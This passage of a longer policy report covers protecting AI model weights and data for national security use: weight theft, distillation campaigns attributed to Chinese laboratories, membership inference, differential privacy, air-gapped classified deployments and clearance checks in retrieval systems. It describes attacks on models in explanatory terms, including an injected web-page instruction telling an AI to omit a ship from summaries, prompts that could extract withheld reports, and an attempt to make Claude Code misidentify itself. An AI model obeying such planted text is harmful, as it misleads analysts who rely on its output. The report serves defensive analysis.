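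Pictures and video make the limit much harder to set. Half an hour of video a day comes to more than a gigabyte per user, so a 10-gigabyte limit would serve eight people. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that send finished video to users. The limit on the language model's servers can then stay close to what text requires.

They also tested three ways of changing the weights themselves:

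- **Making the weights harder to compress.** Extra training of a small model made compression only 3 to 10% more costly.
- **Altering the weights continually while the model's answers stay the same.** Pieces stolen at different times should then no longer fit together. The researchers found a way to undo much of this for a single layer, but rebuilding a whole model was far harder.
- **Hiding a watermark in the weights.** The mark records when and where the company made that copy. Adding one to a layer took a tenth of a second, and it survived further training.

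The researchers prefer the watermark because it is cheap and fairly robust, although they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. The watermark can't prevent a theft, and reading it requires access to the stolen weights. It would therefore be useful if a criminal gang posted a model online, but not if a foreign intelligence service kept the model on its own classified network.

### Where the companies stand

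AI companies publish little about how well they could stop a state from stealing their models' weights. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said its new protections for the weights were aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers and included early limits on outgoing data. These protections correspond roughly to SL3.

Members of Congress have written to AI companies to ask about their security. Letters sent to nine companies in April 2026 asked whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, how they managed insider threats and whether they had policies for reporting security threats to the government (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). *美议员警告AI模型权重遭窃将威胁科技领先优势* (CFi.CN, 2026), a short item on a Chinese financial site, reports that Representative Ro Khanna later asked five laboratories for data on every known attempt by hostile actors to obtain weights.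 Two years after RAND defined its levels, legislators evidently still couldn't tell from public information which level any company had reached.

In their July 2026 agenda, Gekker and colleagues wrote that governments and AI companies had yet to adopt "systematic, sustainable practices" for AI security, and that no single company could handle state attackers. The experts they consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the most important priority. The agenda is not an entirely independent check on RAND, because two people led or helped to write both documents. Three of the agenda's authors also work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories and could profit from the recommendations. The authors disclosed this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for signs of bias.

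### The record of theft

The International AI Safety Report, written by outside experts for governments, found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND's earlier report counted one and arguably two leaks of leading models, citing press coverage of models from Meta and Mistral, but people who already had copies apparently leaked them. Other known cases involve secrets other than weights. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, cites a 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system, which exposed design details, and the case of a former Google employee charged in 2024 with stealing AI trade secrets.

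Nothing public in 2026 clearly changes this. In October, CFi.CN described direct theft of complete weights as still fairly rare, without giving an example. Lotz (2026), in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, quotes a December 8 NSA statement that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". The NSA doesn't say in the quoted statement whether any of them succeeded.

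The lack of known thefts offers little reassurance, because a thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place. RAND notes that the most capable hackers typically stay inside a network for years before being found, and many of its government experts said that most major state operations they knew of had never become public. However, a rival may not need the weights if it can get much of the benefit through distillation, which is easier.

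### Government help and its price

The Cipher Brief argues for government help. Its main concern is models that companies use internally and have not released, since these are often the most capable. Chinese hackers might learn what such a model can do before American officials know it exists. The article recommends that intelligence agencies warn companies about specific threats through classified channels, and that a single federal agency coordinate support for the industry. Gekker and colleagues add that some protections against states cost more than any company can justify commercially. RAND also expected SL5 to require help from the national security agencies.

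The NSA already does some of this work through its Super Intelligence Security Center, formerly the AI Security Center. According to the NSA, the centre looks for weaknesses in AI systems, promotes good security practice and works with companies, universities and national laboratories. The most valuable thing it can offer a company is probably the NSA's own intelligence on who is attacking and how. In October 2026 the centre joined other agencies in issuing guidance on preparing for and managing AI incidents, according to an NSA press release (2026).

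The centre's formal purpose is to secure AI in national security systems and the defence industry, which is narrower than protecting every AI laboratory. Its public description mentions no power to inspect a company or order changes. Its place in the NSA is also uncertain because it sits inside the agency's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that this body's future was unclear when the NSA began a rapid reorganisation in September 2026.

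The NSA's involvement can also slow companies down. VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally delays them. The Trump administration had asked laboratories to pause work that might help break encryption, partly because officials feared that China could steal it. The NSA denied that it was slowing technology down and said its help would let companies develop AI "at full speed with confidence". Both accounts may be partly right. If weak security is a reason to pause research, a laboratory that could show it was secure would have a better argument for continuing.

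Research may also become less open. *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA was considering security clearances for some AI research on cryptography and a right to see important code-breaking results first. Clearances would shut out many foreign researchers. Seeing results first would also give the NSA a conflict of interest, because it both breaks and defends codes and might prefer to keep a weakness secret.

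Customers may also doubt a company's independence. Office of Senator Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) warns that a "black-box" government process could drive companies and foreign governments to Chinese models. It notes that a Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the administration suspended two Anthropic models in June. That doesn't prove the suspension caused the rise, and the senators were objecting to control over who may use a model, which is different from helping to guard its weights.

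DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* that the NSA has a key role in the government's voluntary testing of models. Testing a model through the company's interface creates no new copy of its weights, but a copy held at the NSA would be another target for theft. RAND lists American intelligence agencies among the well-defended organisations that have suffered severe breaches.

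Threat warnings and help with the cost of isolated networks seem worth having, since they give the government no say over what a company publishes or sells. The case for giving the government a first look at research is weaker, and doing so could undermine the other measures. A company that discovers a break-in may hesitate to call the NSA if the agency can delay its next model.

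## Copying a model through its answers: the 2026 distillation warning

A foreign intelligence service that can't steal a model's weights may still be able to copy the model by asking it questions. Encrypting the weights doesn't prevent this, because encryption is meant to leave the model's answers unchanged. If only the owner can decrypt the answers, the model is safe from such copying, but analysts or customers who use a model every day need answers they can read.

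### Three questions that reveal a model

Suppose a coastguard scores ships for smuggling risk. It uses two measurements: the hours a ship had its tracking transponder switched off last week, and the years it has had the same owner. The score is

(3 × hours) − (2 × years) + 5

and the coastguard searches any ship that scores above 10. An outsider who knows the form of the model but not its numbers can write it as (a × hours) + (b × years) + c, then ask for the scores of three invented ships.

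| Hours | Years | Score | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 2a + b + c = 9 |
| 4 | 1 | 15 | 4a + b + c = 15 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 2a + 4b + c = 3 |

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2a = 6, so a is 3. Subtracting the first from the third gives 3b = −6, so b is −2. The first equation then gives c = 9 − 6 + 2 = 5. With these three values, the outsider has an exact copy of the model. Suppose a smuggler's ship has had the same owner for four years. The smuggler can calculate that four hours without a transponder scores 9, which is safe, and that five hours scores 12.

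An attacker can copy a linear model with 1,000 inputs using 1,001 well-chosen queries. Reporting a probability instead of a score hardly protects the model, because many such models compute the probability from the score s with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which the attacker can reverse. For example, a probability of 0.88 means a score of about 2.

### Distilling a large model

Nobody knows how to recover all the weights of a large language model by solving equations, because it has billions of them in many non-linear layers. A copier can instead use distillation to train a model with similar abilities. The copier sends the original model, called the teacher, many prompts and trains a second model, the student, to produce similar answers.

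Suppose the teacher finishes a sentence about a ship with "port" 70% of the time, "harbour" 20% and "dock" 10%. A single answer shows the student only one word, say "port". A common measure of the student's error is −ln q, where q is the probability the student gave to that word. If q was 40%, the error is 0.92, and training that raises q to 70% cuts it to 0.36. The original form of distillation used the teacher's whole list of probabilities, so one example taught the student about all three words. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert writes in the Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies' public interfaces don't reveal enough for that. People who copy a commercial model therefore have to collect a lot of text.

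A model trained on another model's output learns more from worked solutions than from bare answers, so companies often hide their models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide. A laboratory can use such grades for reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training favours the ones that score well.

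Stealing a model's weights gives the thief the whole model, including abilities that nobody has yet prompted it to show. Distillation instead produces a different model, which needs its own design, computers and training and tends to be good mainly at what the prompts covered. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that such copies lack the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. Anthropic says the copies are also unlikely to keep the original's safeguards.

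An imperfect copy may still be enough for evasion, because a disguise that fools a close copy of an image classifier often fools the original too.

### The accusations against Chinese laboratories

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, uncontroversial answers to politically sensitive questions |
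| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' prompts with other customers' traffic. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses and technical records of the requests, some of which led to particular DeepSeek researchers or matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

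Other American companies made similar complaints that month. According to Lawfare, Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, according to the law and policy journal Just Security.

The White House joined in the accusation on April 23, when Kratsios wrote in a memo that foreign entities "principally based in China" were distilling American models on an industrial scale (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models*). He promised to help companies defend themselves and to look for ways to punish offenders. The same week, a House committee unanimously backed a bill to identify offenders and allow sanctions against them.

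On September 8 the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a more detailed warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had named. It says the six took "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share and used grey-market resellers known as "transfer stations". Their software switched to another route when a provider blocked one, and checked the quality of the answers for signs of countermeasures. MiniMax also tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

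The warning gives far more detail than the April memo, but parts of it are hard to accept as written. It says DeepSeek copied a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated both R1 and V3, which may explain some of the list, but not how DeepSeek copied models before their release. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, an open model that OpenAI lets anyone download.

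The agencies also infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the companies' work. The number of queries shows how much the companies wanted the data, but the data could still have had little effect on their models. The agencies add that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies offer no direct evidence that the state directed them.

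Outsiders can do little to check distillation claims, as the dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3 model shows. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when American officials called the model a product of theft in July, several researchers replied that there was no evidence of distillation, and some pointed to its technical innovations. The September warning says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5, but the passage on Moonshot includes no logs or comparisons that would let those researchers test the claim.

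China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The reported statement doesn't address the fraudulent accounts. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to its own scientific strength but had not read the reports in question, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026).

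Americans also build on Chinese models. O'Brien mentions Anysphere, a San Francisco company that based a coding product on a Moonshot model. Moonshot had released that model openly, whereas Anthropic's terms forbid what the Chinese laboratories are accused of doing.

### How much distillation helps

Lambert thinks the effect is real but overstated. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek would have made a negligible difference to a large model. Moonshot and MiniMax collected far more, which would total 150 to 400 billion tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. Interconnects compares this with the 20 billion in one of the training sets for Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert worked on. That much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. But Lambert doesn't regard distillation as a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' abilities. Using it well is a research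 problem in itself, since training a model on a strong model's answers sometimes makes it worse.

*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further and argues that the big improvements now come from reinforcement learning, where the model has to learn from its own attempts. Copied answers give it a useful start, but DeepSeek showed with an early version of R1 that a model can learn to reason without them. Chinese laboratories could also pay Chinese experts to write examples, as American companies pay theirs, but they copy from models mainly because it is cheaper. Zyphra distils other companies' models too, so the writer has an interest in defending the practice.

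Distillation also has legitimate uses. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert agrees that it is important to stop the abuse of interfaces, but he objects to the phrase "distillation attack" because it could discredit a technique that universities and small companies depend on. According to LawAI, Kratsios has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models.

The opposing case starts with computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.AI) combined. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by only seven months on average since 2023. Distillation might help explain why the gap is so small, but so might skilled engineers and smuggled chips. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind"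 is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) single out distillation because its influence is plausibly significant and American companies can do something about it.

Some companies may also need distillation more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent laboratories copy because they lack good data, while those inside large technology companies can use their parent's. The blog noted that Anthropic had not caught any laboratory inside a large technology company. The September warning names Alibaba, which weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. A company may copy data it doesn't need.

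A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the copied data and compare the results, but only the accused laboratories could do this. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions, concedes that the public record doesn't yet show how much any particular laboratory relies on distillation. It was written before the agencies' September warning, which does little to change this.

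### What a model reveals about its training data

A model's answers can also reveal what its owner trained it on. This is a serious risk for an intelligence service that trains models on intercepted messages, because a government that recognises its own messages in the data learns that somebody is intercepting them.

Membership inference means testing whether a particular record was in a model's training data. It works because models usually perform better on examples they were trained on. The attacker trains several models on similar data, half of them with the record and half without. Suppose the models trained with the record have 95 to 99% confidence in their output for it, and the others have 60 to 80%. If the target model's confidence is 97%, the record was probably in its training data.

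A single test of whether a record was in a model's training data is often unreliable, but an opponent can test many records. Suppose the test flags 80% of the records that were in the data and wrongly flags 5% of those that weren't. A foreign ministry gets access to a rival's translation model and tests 1,000 old cables that it sent over one channel. If the rival never had any of them, the test flags about 50. If the rival trained the model on 100 of them, the test flags about 80 of those and 45 of the other 900, for a total of 125. With 125 flags, the ministry still can't be sure about any one cable, but it can be fairly confident that the rival has tapped the channel.

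Reconstruction, also called model inversion, recovers the training data itself. With a face recognition model, the attacker starts from a random image and checks how confident the model is that it shows a certain person. The attacker changes the image slightly, keeps the changes that raise the confidence, and repeats until a face appears. The result is usually a blurred composite of that person's training photographs. Language models sometimes memorise passages word for word, and an attacker who types the beginning of one may get the rest.

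An attacker can copy a model as a first step towards recovering its training data. Trail of Bits' *PrivacyRaven* (2021) describes software that extracts a substitute for the target model, then runs the reconstruction attack on the substitute, whose inner workings the attacker can see.

Updates also leak information about the new data. If a service reports that ten values average 50, then adds another and reports an average of 52, the new value must be (11 × 52) − (10 × 50) = 72. An attacker who compares a model's answers before and after an update exploits the same effect.

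IARPA set up a programme called SAILS (Secure, Assured, Intelligent Learning Systems) to deal with these attacks. It would cover speech, text and images, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *IARPA seeks to apply trusted computing to artificial intelligence* (2018). Contractors were to find new model designs, training methods, or ways of treating inputs and outputs that would resist both membership inference and reconstruction. IARPA was also worried about attacks that reveal statistics about a whole training set, according to Route Fifty's *IARPA seeks to plug privacy holes in AI* (2019). Both articles appeared while IARPA was still drafting its call for proposals, so they describe the programme's aims but no results.

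IARPA had few existing defenses to build on. In slides that carry the agency's name, Kegelmeyer (2019) of Sandia National Laboratories lists six ways for training data to leak and calls the remedies a "distressingly shallow" set of ideas. One is through the model's parameters, which include its weights, and encrypting the weights would help there. But membership inference and many reconstruction attacks need only the model's answers.

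### Limiting what users can learn

Query limits do not protect the coastguard's model, which can be exposed with three questions. They work better for a large model, but only if the owner knows who is asking. Anthropic's figures come to roughly 690 exchanges per fraudulent account, which an honest programmer could easily reach. A limit of 100 per account would have restricted that programmer too, and the laboratories would have needed about 165,000 accounts instead of 24,000 for the same number of exchanges.

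Identity checks make those accounts harder to open. Anthropic has tightened them for students, security researchers and start-ups, because people who set up fraudulent accounts most often posed as one of these. The stricter checks also burden genuine members of these groups. A laboratory can avoid the checks by buying other customers' past conversations, which is harder to stop than a direct attack, according to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. An intelligence agency can protect its own models more easily, because it knows who all its analysts are and can investigate one who suddenly asks ten times as many questions as usual.

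Companies could spot more of these networks by sharing what they find, as the September warning urges. So far they have shared little, partly because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to exchange, according to Just Security.

Less detailed answers slow copying down. If the coastguard reports only "search" or "don't search", the outsider can set the ownership at zero years and keep halving the range of hours to find where the answer changes. Finding this tipping point to the nearest minute within a 24-hour range takes 11 queries, because 2¹¹ is more than the 1,440 minutes in a day. It is 1 hour 40 minutes. Another 11 queries show that the tipping point for a ship with three years under the same owner is 3 hours 40 minutes. Those two points fix the line between searched and unsearched ships, which is all a smuggler needs. The defence has raised the number of queries needed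 from 3 to 22, but the coastguard's own officers can no longer tell a borderline ship from an obvious one. Hiding a language model's reasoning has a similar drawback, since an analyst needs the reasoning to judge whether a lead is sound.

The September warning also advises companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, for instance by giving shallower reasoning, without telling them. But distillers are hard to identify. Suppose 100 of a company's 100,000 accounts belong to distillers, and a detector flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. The company would then give worse answers to 90 distiller accounts and 999 honest ones. SecureWorld notes that heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers. An intelligence agency probably shouldn't alter answers to its own analysts this way, because one of them could act on a bad answer.

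A watermark in the answers can help prove copying afterwards. The owner uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into two halves and makes the model choose words from one half slightly more often. A student model trained on the answers may pick up a trace of this bias. If the student chose the favoured half 51% of the time instead of 50%, a sample of 62,500 words would contain 625 more of those words than expected, five times the typical random variation of 125. Rewording the answers before training weakens the trace. The model also has less freedom to favour one half in computer code or exact quotations, where only one word may be right. As with a watermark in the weights, the owner can't check a copy that a foreign intelligence service keeps to itself.

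### Differential privacy

None of these measures puts a firm limit on what a model reveals about its training data. Differential privacy does, by adding noise during training to limit what any one record can reveal. Take two sets of training data, D and D′, that are identical except that one has an extra record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible resulting models,

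P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and smaller is stronger. (Methods for neural networks usually allow a tiny probability that the limit fails.) An attacker who starts out 50% sure that a record was in the training data can become at most 52.5% sure if ε is 0.1, and at most 73% sure if it is 1. If ε is 10, the ceiling is above 99.99%, which is no protection worth having.

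The usual way to train a neural network like this is to cap each record's influence and then add noise. At each step, the software calculates how far each record would move a weight. Suppose three records would move it by 0.5, −0.3 and 4, and the cap is 1. The software reduces the 4 to 1, so the total is 1.2. It then adds a random number that is typically about 2 in either direction, so the noise is typically larger than the total. With 30,000 records in the same proportions, the total would be 12,000 and the same noise would hardly matter.

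Accuracy therefore falls most on rare examples. A model trained on millions of ordinary phone calls may lose little accuracy, but one that has to recognise a new radar from twelve recordings may learn almost nothing. *Musgrave Ritual* (Saavedra, Wendt and colleagues, 2019) examined how noise and the number of layers in the network affect membership inference. An intelligence service would have to repeat such tests on its own data to find out how much accuracy it would lose.

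Differential privacy doesn't stop distillation, because it hides individual records and leaves the model's general abilities open to copying. It also protects a single cable much better than it protects the channel the cable came from. One record can change the odds by a factor of at most e^ε, and a group of k records by at most e^(kε). With ε at 0.1, that limit is about 1.1 for one cable but about 22,000 for 100 cables from the same channel. To hide the channel, the service has to cap the combined influence of the channel's cables as if they were one record, and the model then learns much less from them.

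## Commercial models on classified networks

Outsiders can't copy a model through its answers if they can't query it, so an agency can protect a model by running it on a network they can't reach. American intelligence agencies have done this since 2024 with models they buy from companies. The company trains the model, and a copy of the weights goes onto an air-gapped network, where analysts can use the model on secret documents. The weights are unencrypted while the model runs, because the agency relies on the network's isolation to protect them. The agency also relies on the company for the next version, and the two may disagree about which uses to allow.

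### From one isolated model to several vendors

In May 2024 Microsoft put a model based on OpenAI's GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for American intelligence agencies. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that the project took 18 months and included overhauling an AI supercomputer in Iowa. Only the US government can reach the network, and about 10,000 people could in theory use the model. William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, said no major language model had run fully cut off from the internet before. The CIA had launched a similar chatbot in 2023, but only for unclassified work. When Microsoft's model launched, the agencies still had to test and accredit it before using it for classified work.

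Chappell described the model as static, meaning that it can read the files a user gives it but doesn't learn from them. Answering a question doesn't change its weights. If it did, one analyst's secret might turn up in the model's answer to another analyst.

Anthropic followed in June 2025 with versions of Claude for national security customers. According to *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025), agencies were already using them, and only people who work in classified environments had access. The company had adapted the models to intelligence documents, languages that matter for national security, and cybersecurity data. The models also refuse less often when they handle classified material, which makes them more useful to analysts who work mostly with such documents. The announcement gives no test results for these improvements.

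By late 2026 the Pentagon was using several suppliers. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on its department-wide AI portal in August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Being on that portal doesn't by itself mean a model runs on classified networks. In September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, and it had begun to deploy leading models tuned for military use (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The move followed a dispute over who controls a model once the government has it.

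### What the air gap protects and what it costs

On an air-gapped network, analysts' questions never travel to the company's servers, and a hacker on the internet can't query the agency's copy of the model or download its weights. The air gap therefore protects the agency's questions, its documents and any extra training it has given the model, but not the company's own copy of the commercial base model.

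Updates also have to cross the gap, and many isolated networks receive data through a one-way link called a data diode. In a common design, the outside end has only a light source and the inside end has only a detector, so no signal can travel back out. Because the inside machine can't report that a file arrived damaged, the outside machine adds check digits or sends the file several times. At one gigabit a second, a 140-gigabyte model takes about 19 minutes to cross, or just under an hour if sent three times.

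Testing takes far longer than the transfer. Suppose a company releases a model every two months, and an agency needs five months to test and approve each one. If the agency can test several at once, its analysts always have a model that is between five and seven months old. If it can test only one at a time, the model may be nearly a year old before its replacement is ready. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in defence and intelligence, treats this delay as a serious problem. It gave agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing to close the gap between the models available to the public and those available to national security staff.

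The software around the model also needs updates. On November 17, 2026, NSANet, the NSA's internal network for classified information, went down during what the agency called "scheduled routine maintenance" (Tucker and Toropin, 2026, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed the outage to maintenance affecting PHP, a programming language common on websites. The NSA had closed its headquarters to most employees by that evening. The network was working again the next day, but logins strained it so much that managers staggered people's arrival times, according to Matishak (2026, *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network*). The trouble appeared to be over by November 20 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar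 say*).

Officials said there had been no attack, and the NSA said its most important work continued. None of these reports mentions AI models, but analysts can't use a model on a network they can't log in to. Isolated networks also run much of the same software as other networks. If an agency delays a security patch, it leaves a known flaw for anyone who does get in, but rushing the patch may break the agency's own systems.

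Companies normally watch how customers use their models, which is how Anthropic traced the accounts that were copying Claude. They can't do this across an air gap, so the agency itself has to look for misuse, odd answers and analysts who ask suspiciously many questions. It also has to decide how much to tell the company about faults. If a fault appears only when the model reads a particular secret report, the agency may be unable to send the company the one example that would help fix it.

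A static model also has no information about events since its training. An agency can import news for the model to read, but outsiders write some of that news. An opponent could publish a web page with a hidden instruction telling any AI that reads it to omit a certain ship from its summaries. The one-way link would carry the page in with the rest of the news. The model couldn't send anything back to the opponent, but an analyst might receive a summary that omits the ship.

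### Checking clearances when a model reads documents

A static model gets its facts from documents that a program gives it with each question. This method, called retrieval, lets an agency keep its existing access rules. Suppose the agency has three reports on a smuggling case, two of them in compartments with the invented names RIVER and STONE.

| Report | Label | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| A | Secret | A freighter unloaded 40 crates on May 3 |
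| B | Top Secret, RIVER | An intercepted call names the buyer |
| C | Top Secret, STONE | An informant gives the address of the warehouse |

An analyst asks who bought the crates and where they went. The system works as follows:

1. A search program finds the reports closest in meaning to the question. It turns every text into a list of numbers and compares the lists. If the question becomes (3, 1) and Report A becomes (2, 1), their score is (3 × 2) + (1 × 1) = 7. A canteen menu that becomes (0, 2) scores only 2.
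2. A guard, the software that enforces the access rules, checks the label on each report and removes any that this analyst may not read.
3. The program puts the remaining reports into the prompt, together with the question.
4. The model answers from the prompt, and its weights stay the same.

An analyst with a Secret clearance learns only about the freighter. A colleague with a Top Secret clearance and access to RIVER also learns the buyer's name. Only someone with access to both compartments gets the address. All three use the same model, and the agency can change a person's access between questions.

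The guard has to remove the reports before the model reads them. If the model reads Report C along with an instruction to keep it from some users, the informant's safety depends on the model following that instruction, and a cleverly worded question may extract the address. The system can also leak information by stating that it found three reports and withheld two, since the first analyst would then know that the case involves something more secret. If the second analyst saves the answer as a new report without the RIVER label, the first may later find the buyer's name there.

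Training on the reports removes this check. Suppose one of the model's weights is 0.500. Training on Report A raises it by 0.003, Report B lowers it by 0.001 and Report C raises it by 0.004, which leaves 0.506. The model uses 0.506 for every user. The guard can't remove Report C's effect when the first analyst logs in, because the report changed a huge number of weights and each later change depended on the earlier ones. If the analyst asks about the crates, the answer might include the warehouse address, since models sometimes memorise passages from their training data.

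The safe rule is to let people use the model only if they are allowed to read everything in its training data. If 3,000 of an agency's 10,000 users have access to RIVER, 2,000 have access to STONE and 500 have both, only those 500 can use a model trained on all three reports. The agency could train a separate model for each combination of compartments, but ten compartments make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. It takes less computing to keep one shared model and train a small set of extra weights for each compartment. The guard then loads only the sets that the user has access to. This restores access checks by compartment, though not by document, and sets trained separately may not work well together.

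Deleting a report is also harder once a model has been trained on it. If a court rules that the agency collected Report B illegally, an agency using a retrieval system only has to delete the report and anything written from it. If it trained a model on the report, it may need to retrain from a copy saved before the model was trained on it.

### How secret is the model itself?

A model trained on public text contains no government secrets, and processing secret reports does not add any if its weights stay fixed. The agency must still protect the prompts, answers and logs, which do contain secrets. Training the model on secret reports changes its status, because its weights may then reveal what the reports contain.

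The general American rules suggest how to classify such a model. Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, covers material made by "generating in new form information that is already classified", and requires the new material to carry the markings of its sources. If trained weights count as a new form of that information, the model in the example would be Top Secret and belong to both compartments. The order also allows the government to classify a collection of unclassified facts if together they reveal something secret. A model trained on public shipping records to find a secret supply route might be classified under this rule.

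The order doesn't mention model weights, and NSPM-11, a White House memorandum, doesn't set a rule for them. The memorandum calls for a policy on the use of AI in national security systems and for a classified annex, both due within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. Either could contain a rule for trained models. Until there is a clear public rule, the cautious course is to give the weights the same protection as the most highly classified document used in training.

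Once a model has been trained on classified data, the company's engineers can't examine it to repair it unless they have the right clearances, and the agency can't send the improved weights back. The model also becomes harder to share within the government. NSPM-11 orders the intelligence and defence agencies to set up exchanges of AI data and models that are "accessible across multiple enclaves", meaning separately protected networks. A model trained on compartmented reports would carry traces of them into every enclave that received it. Retrieval fits such an exchange better, because the agency can share the model without sharing the documents.

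### What NSPM-11 requires of vendors

President Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026, replacing a memorandum from the Biden administration. The new memorandum directs defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, buy the most advanced models from several companies, and plan new high-security computing centres. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the aim is to give soldiers and intelligence staff the most advanced, secure and reliable systems.

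The memorandum relies on companies' cooperation to prevent the theft of models. It gave the NSA and other agencies 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect leading models, including from distillation. The government may share warnings about threats, help vet employees, run joint exercises that attack the companies' models, strengthen data centres, and support research that companies can't do alone. Companies can decline, and the memorandum sets no minimum security standard, such as one of RAND's security levels, for those that do.

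The rule on vendor control is stricter. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the rule concerns capability, a company's promise never to use an off switch may not be enough.

An air gap already meets much of this requirement, because a company can't send a shutdown command to a machine it can't reach. The rule matters more for models that companies run on their own servers, and for anything built into the software before delivery. For example, a licence that expires on a fixed date would stop a model even behind an air gap. An agency can find such a date by reading the code, but ruling out a hidden trigger in the weights would be much harder. The rule also doesn't oblige companies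 to supply the next version, so they could still leave an agency with an ageing model.

Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with the memorandum's policies. The rule also covers subcontractors. An agency head can grant an exception for up to a year, for instance for urgent operations or testing, but must report it to two White House advisers within 30 days. The exceptions probably matter in practice because very few companies make the leading models.

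It is unclear whether a model's own refusals break the rule. They prevent some uses, but an agency that tested the model before buying it knew about them. The Pentagon has tried to settle the matter by contract. According to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026), records obtained through a lawsuit show it wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". Refusals hinder an analyst who needs to read about bomb-making to prevent a bombing. They are also the only limit a company sets that still works by itself behind an air gap, where the company can't see what its customer is doing.

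### The dispute with Anthropic

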